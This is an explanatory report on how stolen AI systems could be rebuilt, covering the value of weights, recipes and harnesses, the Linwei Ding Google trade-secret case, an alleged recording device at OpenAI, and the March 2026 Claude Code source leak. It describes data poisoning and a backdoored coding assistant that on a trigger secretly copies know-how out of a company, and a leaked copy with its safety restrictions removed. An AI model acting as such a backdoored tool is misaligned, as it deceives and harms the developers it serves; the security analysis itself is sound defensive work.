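# How a stolen AI system can be rebuilt: copied weights, leaked designs, data poisoning and the defences against them

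## What a thief can take, and what rebuilding a system requires

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding agent consists of a trained model, the software that runs it, and the materials and know-how that went into making it. Developers keep the model in very large files on guarded servers, the software in code repositories, and the know-how in documents, chat threads and the memories of staff. Because these are stored separately, a thief, whether an intruder or an insider, rarely gets everything. Exfiltration means moving data out of an organisation's systems without permission. Rebuilding means restoring a working system, or at least its abilities, from whatever the thief took. The cost of rebuilding varies enormously depending on which part was stolen.

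### The parts of a system

A language model predicts text by splitting its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and running them through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The learned numbers in that arithmetic are the model's weights, or parameters. They start as random values, and training adjusts them little by little, over trillions of tokens, until the model predicts well. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a common format for an uncompressed model, they take up 5.6 terabytes.

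The architecture is the plan of the calculation: how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect. Without it, the weights are a long list of numbers with no instructions for use, but keeping it secret gives the owner limited protection. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, points out that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Many employees also need to know the architecture for their work, and it is short enough for an engineer to memorise.

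Training code spreads the work of adjusting the weights across thousands of chips. Serving code loads the finished model and answers requests, which customers usually send through an interface called an API. A harness is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and standing instructions. The model itself only predicts text, but the harness lets it search the web, edit files or run tests.

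Training data includes text from the web, purchased collections, answers that experts wrote for training, and text that other models generated. The recipe is the set of choices used to turn this data into a good model: which data to use and in what proportions, how large a model to train for a given budget, which settings to use, and what further training to do after the main run. An algorithmic insight is any technique or design knowledge that makes AI systems better, or cheaper to train or run, and a recipe combines many of them. Rebuilding a system also requires computing power (compute, for short) and skilled people, which a thief can't copy onto a drive.

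### What each part is worth on its own

Running a copied model costs far less than making one. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assume that a chip of that class rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. One running copy would then cost roughly $100 to $200 an hour. The actual cost would be higher because the text being processed also needs memory, but a company could afford to run a copy for years, and even an individual could afford an afternoon at the base rate.

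A thief with a perfect recipe would still have to pay for the final training run. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, and estimate that the final training runs behind its released models made up only 9.6% of it, or about $480 million. At two much smaller Chinese companies, final runs took 22.6% of $141 million (about $32 million) at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million (about $27 million) at Z.ai. The three companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Someone who knows which experiments succeeded can skip many of them, so the final-run figures are a rough guide to the least that the thief would have to pay. Spending has grown since then. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

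The table applies these figures to a thief who has one part and nothing else.

| Part | What the thief can do at once | What is missing | Rough cost of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and train it further | Chips to run it on, serving code, and the architecture if the weights do not reveal it | $100 to $200 an hour and up for one copy of a very large model |
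| Architecture | Study the design | Weights, data, recipe, compute | A final training run plus much of the experimentation |
| Training and serving code | Save engineering time; serve public models more cheaply | Weights or the means to train them | As for architecture, less the engineering already in the code |
| Harness | Attach it to another model | A model as good as the one it was built for | API fees, or chips to run a free model |
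| Training data | Train or fine-tune a model of one's own | Recipe, compute | A final run plus experimentation |
| Recipe | Plan a training run with far less trial and error | Compute, data, engineers | Final runs: about $30 million a year at MiniMax's or Z.ai's scale, $480 million at OpenAI's in 2024 |
| Computing power | Use hijacked machines until the owner notices | A model | Nothing for a free model; a training programme for a better one |
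| Skilled people | Draw on what they remember of designs and failed experiments | Weights, data, compute | Salaries plus a training run |

Free models limit the value of several of these thefts. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. A thief who steals the weights of a general-purpose model much more than four months old therefore gains little compared with downloading an open-weight one.

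People often undervalue training data. RAND treated data as less under a developer's exclusive control because so much comes from public sources or commercial sellers. That is true of raw text, but less true of the expert answers and practice tasks that developers now commission. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars.

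Compute is the part a thief is least likely to be able to steal. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of compute, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that building one gigawatt costs $38 billion up front. Even established companies can spend far less on compute than leading developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, combined. Staff are also expensive, though less so than compute. In an older Epoch AI study of models from around the time of GPT-4, research staff accounted for 29–49% of development cost and hardware for 47–67%.

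### Weights and algorithmic insights

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to its work on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that stealing know-how gives a thief something different from stealing weights. Stolen weights are ready for use, so the thief can run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research. A stolen insight, such as a better training method, gives what they call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it on their own machines to the next model and the one after that.

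Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example of a technique that a thief could take. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A rival that learnt the technique before its publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but it could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable.

All this assumes a rival that trains models. Without compute, data and engineers, a stolen recipe is hard to use, although the thief can still sell it to someone who has them or use it to close one particular gap. A new architecture, or a method for cleaning data at scale, yields nothing until someone pays for a training run. Fine-tuning methods and harnesses, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also count as insights, cost little to apply. A small team can use them to improve a model it downloaded for free, so in this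 respect a stolen harness is more like stolen weights than like a stolen training method.

Insights are also harder to guard than weights. Weights can stay on a few servers, but a training method exists in code, in internal documentation and in its inventors' memories, and it can leak from any of them. Even an important insight can be brief. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that an idea on the order of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A leak does less damage if the insight soon loses its value. Some insights give a lead of weeks before others find the same thing or something better, while others may stay valuable for years. Weights and insights also overlap, because access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

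Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that know-how can make up for missing hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on an order of magnitude less compute. The case supports only a modest version of the claim, because DeepSeek also had plenty of chips and engineers with which to use a good idea. It reported $5.6 million for V3's final run, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

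### How much computing power a better recipe saves

RAND's case for the value of insights leans on an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected some 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores on standard text-prediction tests. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

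L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants to fit. Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so that a newer model behaves as if it were larger and had seen more data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the combined growth of the two factors shows how fast better methods replace compute. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

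If the compute requirement halves every h months, a recipe that is t months ahead needs 2^(−t/h) times as much compute. With the rounded halving time of eight months, a recipe 16 months ahead needs a quarter of the compute, so a training run that would have cost $100 million costs $25 million. At the ends of the confidence interval for the halving time, the same run costs $11 million or $45 million.

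Newer estimates vary much more. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that his best guess was a tenfold yearly fall in the compute required, counting training after the main run, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Including error bars, the published estimates he surveyed ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and finds a halving about every nine months, though the main estimate concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end and tracks the smallest training run that matches an earlier model's level.

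| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute still needed with a recipe 16 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, rounded to eight months | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 25% (11% to 45%) |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) | 29% (7% to 57%) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 5% (0.5% to 40%) |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 0.4% to 2.5% |

"A quarter" is therefore a cautious illustration, not a measurement, and it could also be wrong in the other direction. Ho acknowledges that his 2024 model treated all laboratories as equally good at any given date, and he cites the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

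A thief with little computing power may not get the average saving. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested, along with others they took from the literature, explained less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, against the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. Most of the remainder seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, above all the switch to transformers from the older LSTM networks, which read text one step at a time. If so, a stolen architecture is most useful to thieves who already have the most chips. The finding relies on extrapolating from the experiments to training runs up to about 100,000 times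 larger.

Other evidence suggests that small developers do stand to gain, but from a different kind of secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Among smaller models, some developers matched others' performance with up to 61 times less compute. The two results are compatible, because Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested architecture and training settings, while the advantage that Mertens and colleagues measured can also come from better data, fine-tuning or a stronger model used as a teacher. Ho now suspects that better data accounts for most of what the field calls algorithmic progress. If so, a thief who took the recipe but not the data could miss much of the saving.

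Know-how matters less for the most advanced models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the leading models' performance to compute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the leading developers' training compute grows fourfold in about ten months, which gains them as much as know-how that cuts the compute needed to a quarter.

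The 16-month lead is also generous. The halving rate measures progress across the whole field, where many improvements soon become public. A thief gains only from those that rivals do not already know. If that lead were four months, like the average lag of open-weight models, the stolen recipe would reduce the compute needed by 29%, assuming an eight-month halving time. The comparison is loose because a lag in ability also reflects differences in compute, but a competent rival probably has less to gain from a stolen recipe than the textbook example implies. It may save more by not having to run the experiments behind the recipe.

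### Copying through answers, and poisoned data

Some thieves work only from a model's answers, without access to the developer's files. Each answer carries a little information about the weights that produced it, and model extraction uses the answers to many queries to recover parameters or details of the model's structure. Distillation copies behaviour instead, by training one model on the outputs of another, the teacher, until it acquires similar abilities. Its weights need not resemble the teacher's. Developers often distil their own models. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. An outsider who distils a rival's model through its API also saves some compute, but still needs a model to train and the chips to train it on.

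Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the planter wants. This often creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Poisoning can help or hinder someone trying to copy a model, although it does not copy the model on its own. An attacker can poison a victim's model so that it outputs confidential material when an outsider sends it the right words.

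An attacker can also plant a backdoor in an internal tool, such as a coding assistant that reads a developer's whole codebase, so that it leaks information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a tool that works normally until it encounters its trigger, then copies sensitive know-how to a less secure location or hides it in text that leaves the company. They include this route because security staff at frontier developers worry about it. Their evidence is a laboratory experiment with backdoored models rather than a recorded theft.

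Defenders can poison data too. A developer that expects someone to train on its model's answers or its stolen files can plant false or damaging material in them to make the thief's model worse.

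## Stolen designs: the Google engineer who copied supercomputer documents

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of internal documents to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with start-ups in China. He did not take a model, but the documents described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train its models. They were plans for computing power, which is the hardest part of an AI system to carry away. Because the case went to trial, the public record is unusually detailed about what he copied, what he promised investors and why Google noticed so late.

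### What he copied

Google hired Ding in May 2019 to work on the software platform for its supercomputing data centres. Their AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on one calculation. Software has to divide the work among them, and they have to exchange results quickly. A company that can't coordinate its chips well will leave many of them idle.

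The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates Ding's first upload to 21 May 2022 and the last of the main series to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They based the charges on 105 of those documents, which total 2,425 pages according to the business magazine The Wire China.

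The indictment sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. One covers the internal specifications of the TPU chip's main components, and another covers the design and performance of the machines and larger systems that Google builds from TPUs. A third covers the software that manages TPUs and allocates groups of them to different jobs. Two more cover Google's custom GPU machines and the software that lets GPUs communicate. The last two cover the SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed to move data quickly between machines, and its software. None of the seven covers model weights, training data or the recipe for a model such as Gemini.

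### Two companies and a pitch

Ding had been looking for work in China through a recruiter since 2020. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of the start-up Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, and he made his first upload that month. In June, Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. He accepted without telling Google and kept his job there.

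Ding was in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that stay, and by February he and Yuan planned to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They sought $5 million to $8 million. The Wire China reports that three well-known investment firms met them in April and that none invested. One of the firms, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a more detailed explanation of the implementation before it could judge whether the plan was feasible. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury in their closing argument that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail.

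Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023 and set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds start-ups, accepted Zhisuan into its programme and took a 7% stake. According to prosecutors, the product video in Ding's application showed him explaining technology that Google had built.

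At the firm's investor day in November 2023, Ding claimed in a slide that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. A few days later, he circulated a company document with this plan for Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

### Why Google noticed late

On paper, Google had more than the usual safeguards. It restricted access to sensitive files, logged transfers to outside storage, and compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. It also limited network access for staff travelling in China.

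The monitoring software, however, recognised confidential material partly by identifying details attached to the original files, which Ding's copies lacked. The volume of file transfers also helped hide him. A Google witness described a system that records six million uploads and downloads a day. A filter that wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of those would still give investigators 60 false alarms a day.

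In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed one of Ding's uploads, which had sent 66 files to a second personal account. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. When an investigator questioned him by video on 8 December, Ding said he had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material in his possession, and the investigator closed the case.

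Ding was in China during that call. At his request, a former intern scanned Ding's badge at the California office that week. The indictment describes an automatic alert for this kind of mismatch between badge and login, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag this one.

The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which was after he had signed the statement. Two or three days after he resigned, someone outside the company told Google about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads, the oldest of which had been in its logs for 19 months. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

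### The verdict and what is left of it

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is trade-secret theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body that government controls.

Judge Vince Chhabria thought the prosecution had failed to prove this. Ding had finished taking the secrets by spring 2023, and the evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. Prosecutors pointed to the download in December 2023, but the judge doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen amounted to a new theft. On 20 August 2026 he acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts and upheld the other seven convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially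 overturned* (2026) reports. When he refused a new trial in June, however, he had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. The defence asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, whereas Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

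On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two MiraclePlus funds and a business that one of the funds owns. Rongshu is not on the list. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The sanctions probably hurt MiraclePlus, which backs many other start-ups, more than they hurt Zhisuan.

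### How far the documents could have taken him

Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars to develop. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, reviewed the same 105 documents and found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

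The judge's phrase contradicts the prosecutors less than it seems to. He was deciding whether Ding meant to help the Chinese government, so he was describing Ding's behaviour rather than the documents' value. The documents could have been valuable even if Ding was disorganised. Their value to someone in his position is harder to determine and depends on what else he had.

| What he copied | What it could help with | What he would still have needed |
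|---|---|---|
| Specifications of TPU chips and machines | Designing a similar chip without repeating Google's early mistakes | Chip designers, a factory able to make the chip, time to test and correct it |
| Designs for TPU software | Planning software for such a chip | The chip itself, and engineers to write the code |
| Designs of GPU machines and systems | Laying out a large cluster of bought chips | Thousands of GPUs, servers, a building and a power supply |
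| Designs for GPU software | Getting many GPUs to work on one job | Working code, and a cluster on which to test it |
| Designs for the network card and its software | Faster links between machines | A manufactured card, and code to run it |

Ding had the best chance of using the material in the two GPU rows. His plan with Yuan relied on Nvidia chips, so a TPU specification would be of little use, and he understood the GPU material because he had worked on GPU software at Google. But Google's designs were made for its own machines. A recruiter had passed on the same objection from a Chinese company, which thought Google's infrastructure was so self-built and integrated that its engineers might adapt badly elsewhere.

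He was also very short of money and people. Denain and Wu assume that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which puts a cluster of 10,000 chips at $360,000 to $720,000 a day. The $5 million to $8 million that he and Yuan had sought would have rented one for between one and three weeks. MiraclePlus's standard investment, $300,000 for 7%, would not have covered a day. Zhisuan planned to sell software to organisations that had the chips, so it did not have to own them. But it still needed a product, and it had two full-time employees and one part-time employee.

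According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them. The documents probably helped his career by giving him details he could use to impress investors, though the results were modest.

An established chip designer could have done far more with the documents than Zhisuan could. Ding's list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company, and the Justice Department argued at trial that he had intended to help state-controlled bodies develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. An organisation that already has designers and access to a factory could use TPU specifications to choose between approaches that it would otherwise have to test. This shortcut is worth more in China because the US limits sales of advanced GPUs there. The prosecutors' estimate of the documents'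 value is therefore much too high for Zhisuan but plausible for an established chip designer, although no such buyer appeared.

### A recording device at OpenAI

Know-how leaks through conversation as well as through documents like the ones Ding copied. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The charge is unproven, and the details below are the prosecution's account.

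Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, summarises the complaint. OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, and concluded it had been there for about two days. The engineer had joined the company in July 2025 and was not authorised to enter the room. Prosecutors allege that security cameras showed him near the room on several dates before the recorder was found, and that he had earlier used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and where the leadership sat. They also say he entered the room on 5 October and seemed to check the back of the television. That day, security staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag that also held his wallet and ID.

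According to the Justice Department, executives used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans, dealings with governments and commercial relationships. A recording could reveal which research directions had worked, and so might save a rival with its own chips and engineers months of experiments. RAND's workshop participants feared this kind of leak from an overheard phone call. Nobody could reconstruct a chip design or a codebase from a recording, because these contain far more detail than anyone says aloud. The device's contents were encrypted, and the charge does not depend on whether it captured anything useful.

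### Measures against insiders

Insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. Passwords and firewalls do little to stop insiders, who are already past them. RAND grades defences that protect know-how by the strength of the attacker they should stop, but Ding was not a state-backed spy, and fairly ordinary measures could have limited what he took.

**Need-to-know access** means employees can open only the files their current work requires and must give a reason to see more. Google told the court that it restricted the secrets in this way. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, that some had no confidentiality notice and that patents had already disclosed some of the contents. The trade-secret convictions stood, so Google's precautions were reasonable enough for the law, but if the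 lawyers' figure is right, access to many of the documents was much broader than need-to-know.

Stricter access rules might have kept the TPU's internal specifications from an engineer who mainly worked on GPU software, but not the GPU designs, which he needed for his job. Such rules also slow down honest engineers, who often have to trace a fault to a part of the system that someone else designed. Access to rooms can be limited in the same way, and if the allegations against the OpenAI engineer are true, a door that opened only for people on a list would have been the simplest obstacle.

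**Behavioural monitoring** looks for unusual patterns in what a person does, such as a sudden rise in downloads or a login from an unexpected country. Its success depends on what it counts. Each of Ding's uploads was one event among six million that day, but his total would have stood out, because he sent nearly 600 documents to one private account in the first three months. An alert on that total would have reached investigators in the summer of 2022. He had taken 55 of the 105 documents in the case by then, so the alert could have prevented the theft of the other 50. The badge alert, had it worked, would have exposed him only in December 2023, long after the main series of uploads.

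Someone also needs to follow up on what monitoring detects. When the investigator questioned Ding on 8 December, a search of his older activity would have found the earlier uploads, as it did three weeks later. A web search might also have found the profile of him and his company that MiraclePlus had published in late November.

**Control of personal accounts and devices** works earlier than either of these. A company can stop its laptops from sending files to private storage, and can make confidential documents open only on machines that it manages. This would have been the most effective measure against Ding, because it would have blocked the route he used on the first day. Google logged such transfers but evidently let them through. Blocking them is harder for Google than for most employers, because its staff use its own storage service both at work and at home, so the block has to distinguish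 work accounts from personal ones. It also has to happen before the files leave, because once they were in Ding's private account, Google had no control over what he downloaded to his own computer. Someone could still photograph a screen, but photographing 14,000 pages would take a long time and probably attract attention.

**Departure procedures** cover the weeks around a resignation, when an employee has a reason to take files and little to lose. The employer cuts access to sensitive files, collects company devices and reviews the employee's activity over the preceding months. Google's check on 8 December relied on Ding's word. After he resigned on 26 December, he still had access to the internal network. Two days later he tried to open a large number of documents there, and the system blocked some of them. A review on the day he resigned would have found every upload more than a week before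 his flight. That would have been too late to prevent the copying, but Google would not have needed a tip from outside.

None of these controls can stop an engineer from sharing what they remember. In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal document library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. His contract with Google required him to hold its confidential information "in strict confidence", so he was less free to share what he knew than he claimed. An employer can sue over a breach if it learns of one, but it has no log of what a former employee says in a meeting in Beijing.

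## Leaked source code: Claude Code, March 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that reads and edits a customer's files and runs commands as one of the company's Claude models directs. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included the program's source code, about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files, in a routine update that anyone could download. Unlike the designs Ding copied, which engineers would still have had to turn into a product, this was the working code of a product with annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*.

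### How a debugging file exposed the code

Programmers write software in many separate files, with descriptive names and explanatory comments. Before releasing a JavaScript program, they usually run it through a bundler, which merges the files and minifies the result, making it smaller by removing comments and shortening names. The minified code works the same way but is tedious to read. A source map records which line of the original each part of the minified code came from, so that developers can trace crashes to their cause. *Unbundle-Rewrite-Rebundle* (2024), a study of bundled code on websites, describes source maps as "a key to reverse minification". Many maps also contain a complete copy of the original files, so the reader doesn't need to reconstruct anything.

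Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of software packages. Version 2.1.88 contained a 59.8-megabyte source map, which the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed and publicised on X. Accounts differ on where the readable code was, though they could both be true. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* places it inside the map, while Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage.

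Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step in the release process that should have been better automated. According to Trend Micro, the list of files to exclude from the package did not cover source maps. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* says that some early reports suspected a bug in Bun, the software that bundled the code, but Cherny ruled that out. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) notes an earlier leak in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code also exposed its original code.

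### What the rewrites could do

Within hours, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin had rewritten the program's core in Python using Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent. Jin published the result as claw-code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It collected 50,000 stars in about two hours and 105,000 soon afterwards, according to Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by a competing vendor. Stars are bookmarks that people can add without running the program. The Python version was not yet a full replacement for Claude Code, and the project soon moved to another language, Rust.

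claw-code's *Parity Status* (2026), a file in which the developers compared the Rust version with the original, gives a better idea of what it could do. By 3 April, three days after the leak, the Rust version had 48,599 lines of code by three listed authors. That is about a tenth of the original's length, although line counts in different languages are only roughly comparable.

| Function | State of the Rust version on 3 April 2026 |
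|---|---|
| Running commands; reading, writing, editing and searching files | Working |
| Safety checks on commands | Basic; one module where the original had 18 |
| Managing teams of agents and scheduled jobs | Kept records of them, but had no real scheduler or workers |
| Connecting to outside tools | Partly built |
| Asking the user a question | Returned a placeholder |
| Shortening long sessions, tracking costs | Did not yet match the original |

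The developers tested this version on ten scripted scenarios, using a mock service that imitated Anthropic's API. Such tests can show that the program sends requests properly and carries out the commands it gets back, but not whether it would do real programming work as well as Claude Code. The file's summary lists all nine planned pieces of work as merged into the main version, but the details further down show that the fuller safety checks were still missing.

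The rewrite was a basic coding agent, which can be tiny, so building it very quickly is less impressive than it sounds. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of roughly 100 lines, yet it scored over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, when Claude Code's score was 72.7%. The two scores come from different models, so they don't show which program is better, but they suggest that a good model needs little software around it to fix bugs. Most of the extra code in commercial products deals with safety, recovery from errors, cost and convenience.

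Anyone who wanted the full product was better off using the leaked code itself. Engineer's Codex reports that one developer removed the safety restrictions from a copy, switched on its unreleased features and posted it on a decentralised storage network.

### A harness without a model

None of these copies could do anything without a model. Claude Code is a harness that runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to Claude, which runs on Anthropic's servers. The later instructions for UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, the Rust version, require a paid API key from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider. A Claude subscription doesn't work, so someone who used the rewrite with Claude was still an Anthropic customer. Ten days before the leak, Anthropic had threatened legal action against OpenCode, an open-source harness, because such tools let people use its best model at subscription rates instead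 of paying by the token, according to the developer alex000kim.

A thief could also connect the harness to a different model. Engineer's Codex plausibly suggests, but without measurements, that DeepSeek's or Google's models might write better code inside it. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment that may indicate which parts of the harness would help. In it, Lin and colleagues used software to improve a very simple harness automatically, then tested which changes mattered. The gains came from tools, long-term memory and the code that connects them to the model, while rewriting the standing instructions was not enough on its own. Much of Claude Code's instruction text was already readable in the public package. The leak added a readable version of the rest, including the kinds of components that produced the gains in that experiment.

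The leaked code revealed some know-how that Anthropic had gained by serving many customers. When a session grows too long, Claude Code summarises the earlier part. According to a comment in the code, this step sometimes failed repeatedly, wasting about 250,000 API calls a day, and the fix was to give up after three failures. A rival could copy this fix without first having the problem. It could also study the memory system, which keeps a short index in view and opens longer notes only when needed, or the 23 security checks that each command had to pass.

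The code also showed what Anthropic was planning. It contained 44 feature flags, or switches, for functions the company had not released. One of these functions, KAIROS, was an agent that would work in the background and look for tasks without being asked. The leak also included test results, code names for future models, and a mechanism for planting fake tools in requests to spoil the data of anyone copying Claude's behaviour. alex000kim considered the flags a worse loss than the code, because competitors would still know Anthropic's plans even if it rewrote the code.

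The package did not contain Claude's weights, training data or training recipe, so it would not have helped anyone train a comparable model. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, worried that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help skilled attackers understand the architecture of its models and work around their safeguards. Working around the safeguards seems the more realistic risk, because a program that only sends requests to a model needs very little information about how the model is built.

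Competitors could also learn from the source code of OpenAI's and Google's own coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, which was already public. alex000kim dismissed these as toolkits that reveal less than the leak did, but Barbaste and colleagues, who read the code of all three agents, treat them as full products. They put Codex at about 1.1 million lines, more than twice the size of the leak. They also found that between April and July Codex had adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks, the points at which users can attach their own commands. Ordinary users can see hooks, though, so OpenAI didn't need leaked code to imitate them. By July the leaked copy was out of date, since Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206, but it was still the newest Claude Code source available to Barbaste and colleagues.

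### Takedowns, rewrites and malware

Anthropic withdrew the faulty release and sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright holders have material removed without first going to court. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Many held no leaked code. One belonged to the developer Theo Browne, who had only used his copy of Anthropic's public repository to suggest an edit.

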